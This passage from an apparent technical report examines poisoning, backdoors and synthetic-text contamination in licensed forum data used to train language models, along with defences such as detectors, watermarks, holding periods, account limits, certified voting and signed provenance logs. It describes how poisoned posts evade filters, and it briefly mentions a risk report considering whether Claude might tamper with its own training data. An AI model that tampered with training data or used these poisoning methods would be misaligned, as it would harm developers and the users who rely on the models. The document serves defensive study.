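Gerstgrasser and colleagues supported this reply mathematically in 2024. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the error in their simple regression model grows steadily with each generation if new synthetic data replaces the old, but stays below a fixed limit if all the data accumulates. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable under full replacement for data that follows a bell curve, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

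Other results are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* cites a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This conflicts with the earlier results less than it seems to, because a model can stop benefiting from extra data without getting worse each generation. The same paper cites a complaint that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures, which explains some of the disagreement. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* says that a collapsed model is nearly impossible to recover. Even if that is true, a developer that still has the original text can train another model.

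*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, from October 2026, adds a condition to the optimistic result. It studies systems that first select which features of the data to use and then fit a model to them. Accumulating data helps only if the selection step keeps the features that matter. If contaminated data makes it drop one, the harm occurs before the model is fitted. By analogy, a text pipeline might fail if its quality filter had learned from chatbot prose and discarded human posts that sounded different, but the paper did not test this.

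Commercial models have kept improving as machine-generated text has spread across the web, which is good evidence against the most dramatic forecasts of harm. It is weaker evidence that models retain rare knowledge, because few public tests measure this.

### Why a live feed is a special case

A feed's new deliveries contain more machine-written text than its archive. On the web, the difference can be large. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of substantial AI writing or editing on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026, but on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release.

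Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, give a higher overall figure of about 24% of pages in all languages in August 2026. Their estimate corrects for detectors' errors in both directions, while the 10% is a raw share of flagged pages. They found that the share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. The share among new articles may have levelled off. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that mainly machine-written articles have stayed at around half of new ones since early 2025. Graphite used three detectors and puts their average error rates below 2%. The share of all pages can still rise as new pages accumulate alongside old ones.

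The share of machine-written text in the training data depends on how the developer uses the feed. Suppose a developer holds 900 million old posts, of which 1% are machine-written, and receives 100 million new ones, of which 10% are. The share is 1.9% if the developer trains on all the posts, but 10% if it updates the model on only the new ones.

*ForTIFAI* (2025) tests a setup closer to this situation than the simple theories are. Each round adds both fresh human text and synthetic text, but the human proportion keeps falling, and the paper measures how many rounds pass before the model's performance drops below a threshold. In a real feed, the human text also covers new subjects over time. An archive from 2021 will preserve reports of a valve fault in an old boiler, but it can't help with a boiler that went on sale in 2026. If most of the posts about the new boiler come from chatbots, the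 developer has no older human account to use instead.

The developer's own model will also have written some of the new posts. When people paste ChatGPT's answers into Reddit, the feed that OpenAI pays for can return them under a human user's name. OpenAI's models can then train on their own output, as models do in the collapse experiments. People choose which answers to post, which should help, because somebody who tried a repair that failed probably won't recommend it.

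Votes are a less reliable safeguard. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments scored about as well as human ones, and sometimes better, so a developer that selects popular posts won't necessarily select human ones. Moderation seems to work better, provided the developer acts on deletions. Ma and colleagues found that the share of flagged answers fell sharply in communities that banned machine-written answers and rose slightly in the others.

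### What a detector would throw away

A developer could run a detector over each delivery and drop whatever it flags. The table is based on a delivery of a million posts and a detector that is assumed to catch 90% of the machine-written ones. It uses the 1.7% false-positive rate measured on Reddit, except in the last row, which uses the 0.01% that Pangram claims.

| Delivery | False-positive rate | Machine posts removed | Human posts discarded | Human share of everything discarded |
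|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine text (old archive) | 1.7% | 0 | 17,000 | 100% |
| 3% machine text | 1.7% | 27,000 | 16,490 | 38% |
| 13% machine text | 1.7% | 117,000 | 14,790 | 11% |
| 3% machine text | 0.01% | 27,000 | 97 | 0.4% |

In the second row, 3% of a million posts is 30,000 machine posts, of which the detector catches 27,000. It also flags 1.7% of the 970,000 human posts, which is 16,490. More than a third of the posts it removes are human, even though it correctly classifies 98% of human posts. If every post in Reddit's reported $60 million-a-year feed to Google were worth the same, the discarded human posts would be worth about $1 million. The first row shows that when a detector runs on text from before ChatGPT, almost all the posts it removes are human.

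Most developers can spare 1.7% of their text, but filtering removes more of some groups' writing than others'. Ibrahim and Zaki note that detectors like theirs have a documented bias against people who write English as a second language. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of posts by Reddit users who were probably autistic, against 1.5% of posts by others. That gap is small, and some of the posts may have been machine-written, but a filter that repeatedly removes the same minority's writing will cause some of the loss of variety it was meant to prevent.

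The 90% assumption is also optimistic for much of what a feed contains. Forum comments are often short, and Ibrahim and Zaki had to exclude anything under 200 characters. Even on longer comments, Fast-DetectGPT couldn't reliably distinguish machine text from human text. Detection is worse in other languages, and Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars caught only 15% of machine text in a multilingual test.

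Published accuracy figures also tend to come from easy cases, such as whole articles that a chatbot wrote from a one-line request. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on tasks that Wikipedia editors give to chatbots, including extending a paragraph, summarising an article and making a biased sentence neutral. Accuracy was 10–40% lower than in earlier tests. Detectors trained on these tasks could also handle the easy cases, but not the other way round. The researchers conclude that most detectors are too unreliable for automatic use on platforms like Wikipedia.

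High agreement between two detectors partly reflects chance, because most pages are human-written. Pew Research Center, which published the study by Bestvater and colleagues, found that two versions of Pangram agreed on 96% of pages. Two detectors that flagged pages independently, at the same rates as these versions, would agree on about 90%.

A developer can still use a detector without automatically deleting what it flags. Wiki Education treats a flag as a reason for a person to check the sources. A developer could also give flagged posts less weight, or track the share of posts flagged in each community and investigate a sudden rise.

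### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a chatbot's developer adds as the model writes. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to mark half of the possible next words as favoured at each step, then nudges the model towards them. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured words in a post.

Watermarks, like detectors, work less well on short text. By chance, about half the words people write are ones the watermark favours. If watermarked text uses favoured words 70% of the time, a watermarked 200-word post will contain about 140 of them. Fewer than one in ten million human posts of that length would contain as many, so false positives would be very rare. But a watermarked 20-word comment would contain only about 14, and roughly 6% of human comments of that length would contain at least that many.

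Rewording also weakens the pattern, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Other companies may not use one, or may keep the key secret, so the absence of a detectable watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Proof that a person owns the account doesn't show this either, since people paste chatbot answers under their own names. But a developer that watermarks its own chatbot's answers has the key, so it can find many of the longer ones when they come back through the feed and leave them out of the next model's training data.

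## Which checks at the point of ingestion help?

The most useful checks rely on what moderators find out later and on what hostile posts have in common. A developer can hold a delivery until moderators have had time to react, look for accounts that push the same claim, and limit how much any one account contributes. Judging posts one at a time is much less effective, because a hostile post can be fluent, polite and on topic. No check reliably stops a patient attacker who writes varied posts from accounts that look unrelated.

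### Waiting for the moderators

A holding period is a delay between receiving a post and releasing it for training. Carlini and colleagues proposed one for Wikipedia's snapshots, to stop frontrunning. Wikimedia would hold each copied article for a day or so and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. By their figures for reverted edits, a one-day delay would let through a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute delay. The corrections must come from trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete accurate text.

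Delaying ingestion catches vandalism but misses long-running campaigns whose posts nobody reports. A polite false claim about a water heater is no easier to spot after a month than after an hour, so a longer delay doesn't help.

Holding data before use makes it less fresh, which matters much less for training than for live answers. A week's delay makes little difference to a model released months after its data was collected, but a chatbot answering questions about this morning's power cut needs today's posts. A developer can send the same feed to its search system immediately and to its training store after a hold, but the hold then doesn't protect the search system.

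One fixed delay won't suit every community. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could target quiet articles, or languages with few moderators. A developer could use past deletion messages to measure how long removals usually take in each community, and base that community's delay on the result. A community with no removals may have no active moderators, so the developer should be wary of it.

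### Collecting at unpredictable times

Carlini and colleagues also suggested that Wikimedia copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a false edit made at a random moment would have roughly a 10% chance (2.5 ÷ 24) of being online when the article was copied. They estimated that this would protect 89.5% of articles.

This assumes that the attacker doesn't restore the edit. An attacker who restores it from a new account after each reversion could keep it live all day with about ten edits.

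Random timing mainly helps with bulk files that the licensor prepares. With a stream, the only date worth hiding is when the developer freezes its data, and hiding it adds little if the developer already holds every post for a week.

*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends random ordering and a hold, and notes that both depend on curators who can recognise a malicious edit.

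### Deletions, edits and earlier versions

To act on a deletion message, the developer has to find its own copy of the post, so it has to keep the platform's identifier attached to the text through every later step, including filtering and merging into larger files. This is awkward in many pipelines because a training file is just a long run of text.

Developers can also use removed posts to find related ones. If a moderator removes a post that recommends an unknown supplement, the developer can search every other community for the same product and the same account. However, the feed has to distinguish moderators' removals from users' deletions of their own posts, such as those Stack Overflow users attempted in protest in 2024.

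It is safer to restart the holding period at each edit and keep using the previous version until the new one has lasted as long. If the developer checks only the first version, an attacker can post something harmless, wait a week and then add an advert.

The developer can also compare the two versions. Most edits fix spelling or add detail, so the useful signs are specific changes such as a new link, a different dose, or a different package name in an old answer that already has hundreds of votes. This check would have caught the app link in the cholesterol post on Reddit, but it can't catch anything that was in the first version.

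Graf and colleagues propose a similar check for web crawls. It would compare successive copies of a page and treat pages with new user-written text as riskier. On a forum, the check would flag every active thread, so comparing versions of the same post is more practical.

### Keeping comments apart from articles

Quality filters usually judge whole pages, so a planted comment can pass along with the page it appears on. In simulations by Graf and colleagues, a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia got through on a page that scored nearly 300 times the passing threshold.

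One proposed defense is to remove comments before filtering or run them through a separate filter. A licensed feed makes this easy, because comments usually arrive as separate records. The developer can lose that advantage by joining each thread into one document before filtering.

A developer loses little by dropping readers' comments from a newspaper's feed, but comments are much of what the developer is paying for in a Reddit feed. The developer could score each Reddit comment separately but give the filter the rest of the thread as context, since a comment like "the second one worked for me" means nothing on its own.

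Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. In a feed, the nearest equivalent is to give less weight to new accounts. This makes attacks harder, but it also penalises the newcomer who joined to report a fault nobody else has described.

### Filters that judge one post at a time

Ordinary filters catch crude poison. *Winter Soldier*, a 2025 experiment on hidden poisoning of pretraining data, made no attempt to disguise its poisoned documents, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them as low quality.

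Filters do much worse when the poison looks normal. In a test described in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 harmless ones from a set of mathematics problems. They tried anomaly detectors, which look for statistically unusual items, and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most configurations of these filters found none of the poison.

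The best filter had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of the poison that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1. The researchers set the anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the examples, or about 100, so this score corresponds to roughly 38 correct flags and 65 false alarms. Flagging 2% at random would have caught about two poisoned examples, so the filter did better than chance but still missed most of the poison. The poisoned examples were ordinary, relevant questions with ordinary answers, which left the filter little to detect.

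Even a defender who knows how the attack works may be unable to filter out the poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences on one kind of poisoned fine-tuning data, and none reliably removed the poison, including one that had another model paraphrase every example. But most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the attack's success depended on the poisoned share, so the result is weak evidence of how the defences would handle a few hundred poisoned posts in a large feed.

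### Copies and coordinated accounts

A campaign has to repeat itself to have an effect, and the developer can look for the repetition. Near-duplicate detection usually starts by cutting each post into overlapping runs of words, then calculates

similarity = runs that both posts contain ÷ all the different runs in the two posts.

A 50-word post has 46 runs of five words. If someone copies it and changes one word in the middle, five runs change and 41 stay the same. The two posts then share 41 of their 51 distinct runs, a similarity of about 80%, which most systems would flag. But if the copier changes every fifth word, which a language model can do in seconds, every run contains a changed word and the similarity falls to zero.

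Software can also compare posts by meaning. It converts each post into a list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar lists. This finds reworded copies, but it also matches honest posts, such as those from thousands of users complaining about the same faulty phone update on the same day.

Account records help tell these cases apart. If the feed includes account names and posting times, a developer could search it for accounts that push the same obscure brand together, as Tang and colleagues did. An attacker can evade this search by using each account once and spreading the posts over a year, but that is slower and needs many more accounts.

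*TraceGuard* (2026) applies a related idea to captioned images. Poisoned items must have something in common to push a model in one direction, so the software looks for patterns shared by many items. It sets how much to remove without needing the amount of poison as an input. It suppressed a variety of attacks across 19 test configurations, but it also removes good items from clean datasets, and attackers who know the method may be able to adapt. The tests used captioned images, so they don't show how well the idea works on forum posts.

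### Limits on one author or one claim

Limiting how many posts one account can contribute works even if nobody recognises the hostile posts. The 1,985 accounts in the Chinese network published 466,357 articles. With a limit of 20 per account, a developer would take at most 39,700 of them, less than a tenth.

However, the bicycle campaign within that network used 188 accounts and averaged only about six articles from each, so a limit of 20 might hardly affect it. To reduce a campaign like that, the developer also needs to limit how many posts can make the same claim, such as at most 50 that praise any one little-known brand.

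Both limits discard good text. A few experts write many of the best answers on sites like Stack Overflow, and the developer would lose most of their work. The developer could exempt accounts with long, clean histories, but attackers would then have more reason to steal those accounts.

A limit on claims is also hard to apply to backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant their gibberish backdoor, so a developer could in principle stop it by keeping fewer than 100 documents that contain the trigger. But the developer doesn't know the trigger, and if it limits every rare phrase, it will also discard legitimate documents, such as those about a new phone whose name reaches the limit within a day.

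NSA, CISA and FBI recommend consensus checks for crawled data, such as trusting a picture's caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, as Carlini and colleagues had suggested. This advice needs care because a consensus check favours repeated claims, while a limit on claims penalises them. The two are compatible only if the developer counts independent sources. If the developer counted accounts instead, the 188 accounts that promoted one bicycle brand would look like strong agreement.

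The May 2025 guidance from NSA, CISA and FBI also suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. This may dilute false claims about a subject, but Souly and colleagues later showed that simple backdoors work about equally well however much clean data surrounds them.

### Rewriting the text

Rewriting web text with a language model before training removes some kinds of poison much better than others. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds, each in more than 250 web pages that had already passed the quality filters. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

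| Planted text | What survived the rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| The preceding text repeated after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger 6.7%, answer 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost all of the crude poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. That makes sense, because a good paraphrase preserves a text's claims. Rewriting is therefore a poor defence against marketers and propagandists.

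The result for triggers may also be too encouraging, because the reported tests used a short, meaningless string that a paraphrasing model is likely to drop. A company name in a file path, like the one Hu and colleagues used in their agent backdoor, would probably survive more often, because a good paraphrase keeps names. Rewriting also replaces human writing with machine prose, so a developer that rewrites everything may lose some of the variety it is paying for.

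### How much can a human audit find?

Suppose a delivery of 10 million posts contains 250 poisoned ones, and staff read a random sample of 10,000. Each post they read has a 0.0025% chance of being poisoned, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000025)^10,000 ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

The reviewer must then recognise the poisoned post. If a reviewer recognises one in five, which may be optimistic for well-written posts, the chance of success falls to about 5%.

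A clean result isn't very reassuring either. If a random sample of 10,000 posts contains no poison, the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.03%. A delivery of 10 million could still contain almost 3,000 poisoned posts, about twelve times the number in this example.

Targeted checks do better because hostile posts are not a random selection. They may come from new accounts, mention the same rare name or contain late edits. The last column of the table assumes that software uses such signs to choose the 10,000 posts that staff read, and that staff recognise one poisoned post in five.

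| Posts read | How the developer chooses them | Poisoned posts expected | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | At random | 0.25 | 5% |
| 120,000 | At random | 3 | 45% |
| 600,000 | At random | 15 | 95% |
| 10,000 | Software that picks out 2% of the poison | 5 | 67% |
| 10,000 | Software that picks out 20% of the poison | 50 | Over 99% |

At 30 seconds a post, reading 10,000 posts takes about 83 hours and reading 600,000 takes 5,000 hours. An 83-hour audit of posts selected by software is more useful than a random audit twelve times as long, even if the software misses 98% of the poison.

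Staff will also recognise more of a campaign's posts if they see related posts together, and finding one can lead them to the rest, as it did for Tang and colleagues.

A small random sample is still worth reading, because targeted software finds only the kinds of attack that somebody expected.

### A trial run on a small model

Before adding a delivery to its main training run, a developer can take two copies of an existing small model, train one on the new delivery and the other on an older one, and compare their answers to the same questions. This need not take much compute. Graf and colleagues' largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on about 52 billion tokens in about nine hours, using four server nodes with H100 chips. At 50 tokens a post, a delivery of 10 million posts would contain only about 500 million tokens.

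The trial has to use the whole delivery. The number of poisoned posts matters most for simple backdoors, and a 1% sample would contain only two or three of the 250.

A small model can reveal belief manipulation if the campaign is large enough. But 250 short posts contain about 12,500 tokens. The smallest dose in Graf and colleagues' brand-preference experiment was twice that, and it moved their smallest model by 3 points. The developer also has to ask the model about the right brand, and could choose the questions automatically from names that appear much more often in the new delivery than in earlier ones.

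Backdoors are harder to detect because the testers don't know the trigger and a small model may not learn the behaviour. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor worked in about half of single attempts on their largest model but hardly ever on their smallest. A trial on the smallest model would have looked almost clean even if the testers had known the trigger.

A small training run also doesn't directly show how much general damage bulk poison would do to a larger model, because both constants in the damage formula that Halder and colleagues fitted rose with model size. A bad result is still a good reason to hold the delivery back, but the delivery could harm a much larger model even if the small run shows no problem.

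### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

All the checks so far may fail against an attacker who knows about them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, described a defence that comes with a proof. It has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to exactly one of many partitions.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each partition.
3. For each question, all the models vote and the most popular answer wins.

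A poisoned example can corrupt only the model trained on its partition, so it can change at most one vote. Changing a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. The result is therefore safe from k changed examples if

leader's votes − runner-up's votes ≥ 2k + 1.

If 400 of 500 models choose one answer and 100 choose another, the gap is 300 votes. An attacker who changes 149 examples can narrow the gap only to 2, so the answer provably stands whatever those examples contain, even if no one detects them.

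The strength of the guarantee depends on how much data each model needs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that models learn easily, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that at least half of the test answers would not change even with more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, they could guarantee this for only nine inserted images.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no defence can do much better than partitioning. According to the conjecture, if a model needs at least n clean examples to learn a task, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N ÷ n poisoned ones. Partitioning comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided each model learns from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is right, partitioning gives weak results on hard tasks because they take more examples to learn, which lowers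 the limit for any defence.

This is a problem for pretraining, which needs enormous amounts of text. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model into 500 partitions would leave 520 million for each model. At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, which is far too small to be a useful assistant. Giving each of the 500 models 260 billion tokens would mean collecting and training on 500 times as much text.

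Fine-tuning needs much less data, so partitioning is more practical there. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method from choosing a label to writing text. Text is harder to protect because each word depends on the previous ones, so a single changed word can alter the rest of the answer. The paper therefore distinguishes a guarantee that the answer won't change at all from a guarantee that the attacker can't make the model produce one particular harmful answer. The second is often what matters, since a change of wording can be harmless.

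Researchers tested a voting defense on an agent that chooses which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 partitions of 100, fine-tuned a copy of an open model with 1 billion parameters on each, and had the copies vote on which tool to use. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent use a different tool. The voting models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

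The system responds slowly because all 500 models have to answer every request. On one graphics chip, the response time rose from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Ghitu and Wicker note that running the models in parallel would bring it back to 0.3 seconds, but that takes far more hardware. They also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model, which made responses up to 5.9 times faster but lowered the median guarantee to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

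Voting among models can also help, even without a strong guarantee. In a separate test, 10% of a dataset of people's preferences between answers was poisoned. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but at most 5.73% of the time against a group of 20.

The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in that model could corrupt every vote. The limit of 249 examples is also low for a forum, where one person could write that many posts. If a developer assigned whole accounts to partitions instead of single posts, the same proof would cover 249 hostile accounts, however much each one wrote.

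### What developers have disclosed

Developers say little about which of these checks they use. Anthropic's (2026) summaries of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, published in September and October, mention "several data cleaning and filtering methods" and name two, deduplication and classification. They don't specify what the classifiers detect or whether Anthropic treats licensed data differently from crawled pages.

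According to a risk report Anthropic released in February 2026, the company runs a limited set of automatic filters over much, but not all, of its training data, and staff regularly check samples by hand. It expects to catch most attempts to put egregiously harmful data into fine-tuning, and attempts to put large amounts of suspicious data into either stage of training. But it says this "is not sufficient" to rule out the risk. Anthropic redacted part of the passage to protect its intellectual property.

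That passage is about whether Claude itself might tamper with training data, but it applies reasonably well to outsiders. A few hundred polite posts about a water heater are neither egregious nor a large amount, so Anthropic would not expect to catch them.

Automatically screening every document takes little computation compared with training. In a 2025 research project, Anthropic scored each document in a pretraining dataset for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a multi-stage filter that used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. Both projects aimed to remove dangerous knowledge, such as information relevant to biological weapons, which can be recognised by its subject. Poisoned documents can be about anything, so the same amount of screening would protect much less against them.

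The Allen Institute for AI has published the filters behind its Dolma 3 dataset, which let Graf and colleagues measure what gets through. Attackers can also use the published filters to test poisoned data in advance, though doing so didn't significantly help in that study.

Developers can publish test results for their filters without revealing the filters themselves. The NSA, CISA and FBI call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor", but say developers should ideally provide evidence, such as test results, that their methods work. A developer could plant harmless marked posts in its own feed and report how many its checks caught.

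## What can signatures and provenance records prove about a feed?

Signatures and provenance records can show that a post is the one the licensor sent and that it existed by a certain date, but not that it is true or harmless. A rival manufacturer can pay a person to post a false claim about a water heater, and that post can still arrive unaltered from the real platform with a complete edit history.

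A provenance attestation is a verifiable statement of where data came from, when, and what anyone has done to it since. The term covers at least five claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the post in transit | A hash with a signature | The post was hostile before it left the platform |
| It came from this licensor | The licensor's signature | An intruder published it through the licensor's own system |
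| It existed at this time | A timestamp from an independent party | It was already false then |
| It has this edit history | A signed chain of versions | The first version was hostile |
| A human wrote it | Nothing conclusive; checks cover the account, not the text | The human was lying, or pasted a chatbot's answer |

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number. A crude one might add up the letters' positions in the alphabet, so "leak" becomes 12 + 5 + 1 + 11 = 29. This would catch many typing errors, but "kale" also comes to 29, and an attacker could easily write a hostile text with the same total as the original. Cryptographic hash functions are designed to prevent that. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 32-byte number that changes completely if a single letter changes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same result.

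A hash sent with the data doesn't protect it from an attacker, because someone who can change the delivery can also replace the hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The licensor creates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one. Its software uses the private key and the hash to calculate a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge it without the private key. The developer has to get the public key by a safe route, because an attacker who substituted their own key could sign altered data that would pass the check.

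Most APIs already use encrypted connections, which stop outsiders from altering data in transit, but that protection ends when the data arrives. A developer can still check a signature a year later to find out whether someone inside the company has changed the stored copy, or to show an auditor that the licensor sent a particular post.

The point at which the licensor signs also matters. If the Polish Press Agency had signed its dispatches automatically in 2024, the false mobilisation report would probably have carried a valid signature, because the intruder had reached the agency's own service. Signing helps more against an intruder who reaches only the delivery system, provided the platform signs each post when the user submits it and keeps the private key where the delivery system can't reach it.

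### One post in a batch of a million

A licensor could sign every post separately, but the signatures would take up a lot of space, especially the newer kinds designed to resist quantum computers, which often run to thousands of bytes. Separate signatures also wouldn't show that a post was missing. A Merkle tree lets the licensor cover a whole batch with one signature. For a batch of four posts, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

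1. The licensor hashes each post, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. It joins a to b and hashes the pair to get ab, then does the same with c and d to get cd.
3. It joins ab to cd and hashes them to get a single number, the root, which it signs.

To prove that post C belongs to the batch, someone supplies C along with d and ab. The checker hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the signed root. Changing one letter of C would change c, then cd, then the root, so the comparison would fail.

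The proof for four posts takes two hashes. Eight posts need three, and each further doubling adds one more. Twenty doublings give 2^20 = 1,048,576 posts, so proving that one post belongs to a batch of about a million takes 20 hashes, or

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes,

plus the signed root. A full list of the batch's hashes would take about 33.5 million bytes.

This proof is for somebody who has only one post. For example, an outside investigator could confirm that the post behind a suspicious answer came from a licensor's delivery without seeing the other million posts, which the licence may require the developer to keep confidential. A developer that has the whole batch doesn't need the proof, because it can rebuild the tree and check the root. Each proof is 640 bytes, about three times as long as a typical short comment, so it makes more sense for the developer to keep the hashes and build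 proofs on request than to store one with every post.

### When a post existed, and how it changed

A licensor can put any date on a record before signing it, so it needs a third party to prove the date. It can send each batch's root to an independent timestamping service, or publish the root somewhere hard to alter later, such as a printed newspaper. This proves that the batch existed by that day, but a post in it could have been written ten years earlier.

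This makes a dated archive valuable as a source of human writing. If a post provably existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a person almost certainly wrote it. A root published in 2021 would prove that the archive's posts existed by then, but a root published today would not, because someone could have written the posts last week and dated them 2021. Developers and licensors that didn't record hashes at the time can't do so retroactively, though an independent archive's old copy might serve as evidence instead.

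Each signed version in an edit history can include the hash of the one before. If the licensor later removes or rewrites an old version, the chain no longer matches the hashes that customers hold. The chain can't reveal a version that the licensor never recorded. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow publish earlier versions of their pages, so an outsider can check some of what they deliver. Reddit shows readers only the current text, so a developer has to trust Reddit's record of earlier versions. A signed history helps only if the developer's software compares the versions.

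### Catching a licensor that sends different versions

An intruder, or a dishonest employee of the licensor, could change a post for only one customer. The altered copy would have a valid signature, and that customer couldn't see what other customers received.

Web browsers faced a similar problem. They rely on certificate authorities, organisations that vouch that a key belongs to a particular website, and an authority that vouches for an impostor can do a lot of damage before anyone finds out. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes public logs of certificates that anyone can audit. The logs let people notice a bad certificate but don't prevent one from being issued. They are append-only, meaning the operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without being detected, because a Merkle tree allows a short proof that today's log contains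 everything in yesterday's.

A licensor could run the same kind of log for its feed:

1. It adds an entry for every post and every edit, with the post's identifier and the hash of its text.
2. Every hour, it signs and publishes the log's size and its root.
3. It sends each post with a proof that the entry is in the log, and the developer rejects any post without one.

Suppose one developer receives "leaks after two years" and the others receive "leaks after ten years". If both versions are in the log, anyone who looks up the post will find two conflicting entries. If only one is there, whoever received the other has no valid proof that their version is in the log. The licensor could keep two logs, but they would have different roots at the same size, and the developers would find out as soon as they compared roots. The licensor would have signed both roots, so it couldn't blame a transmission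 error. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the certificate standard, counts it as evidence that a log has not operated correctly if the log acknowledges an entry but can't prove that it contains that entry.

Someone would have to compare the signed roots, and rival AI companies might prefer to leave that to an auditor, who would need none of the licensed text. Licensors can also have honest reasons to send different versions, such as removing personal details for one customer, so the log would need to label these. Since people could guess a short comment like "me too" and look for its hash, the licensor should add a secret random number to each post before hashing it. The log would still not help against a hostile post that every customer receives in the same form, which is what an ordinary forum attacker produces.

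### Labels for files, datasets and models

Content credentials, a standard from an industry coalition called C2PA, attach signed information to a media file about its origin and later edits. They suit a news agency's photographs better than forum posts, because copying text into a comment box usually removes them. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend using them to track provenance, but warn that this information alone doesn't show whether the content is true.

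Records that follow a dataset provenance standard describe the dataset as a whole. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published one such standard in 2024 that covers a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. A developer could learn from such a record that a newspaper's feed includes readers' comments, but not which comments are malicious.

A bill of materials for an AI system lists the datasets, models and software that went into it, as similar lists already do for ordinary programs. If the list records which deliveries went into each model, the developer can quickly work out which models a compromised delivery affected, though the list doesn't keep poison out. It has to identify each delivery, ideally by its signed root, because an entry like "Reddit, 2026" would be too vague.

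Official advice suggests that adoption of these records is still early. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, New Zealand's copy of guidance that eight countries released in March 2026, tells organisations to require AI bills of materials but also calls them "emerging". It says methods for showing every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development. The agencies want wider adoption, so they have little reason to understate it, though their descriptions aren't a count of how many companies use these records.

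### What governments advise

In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their partners recommend signing the original data, having each person who changes it sign the new version, and keeping the changes in a signed, append-only record. They also advise developers to sign each dataset on arrival and verify their database before every training run. If that check fails, developers should stop the training and audit the whole database. The agencies recommend signatures that resist quantum computers, which could one day forge some of the kinds in common use.

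These measures suit a developer's own storage, where the people who change data are employees. On a forum, asking everyone who edits a post to sign it would mean giving keys to millions of pseudonymous users. The platform would more likely sign for them, and its signature would show only which account made the edit.

The agencies also urge developers to consider requiring data providers to certify formally that their systems are free of *known* compromised data. A platform that has never looked for hostile posts could honestly certify this. The agencies ask more of the curators of web-scale datasets, who should certify, as far as they are able, that a dataset contains nothing malicious or inaccurate when they publish it. No large forum could certify that with much confidence. Whether licensors promise anything similar depends on their contracts.

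The March 2026 guidance, led by Australia with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, is blunter about the limits of cryptography. NCSC-NZ warns that a hash or signature "only verifies integrity against the source" and misses any changes made before publication. For a forum feed, those changes include almost every attack by an ordinary user.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the changes, describes the advice on quarantining and testing data as new. Under this advice, organisations should keep outside data on isolated systems, scan it automatically for problems including poisoning, and move it inside only once it meets a basic level of security. A holding period does part of this for a feed, but the guidance doesn't specify which scan would recognise a fluent false post.

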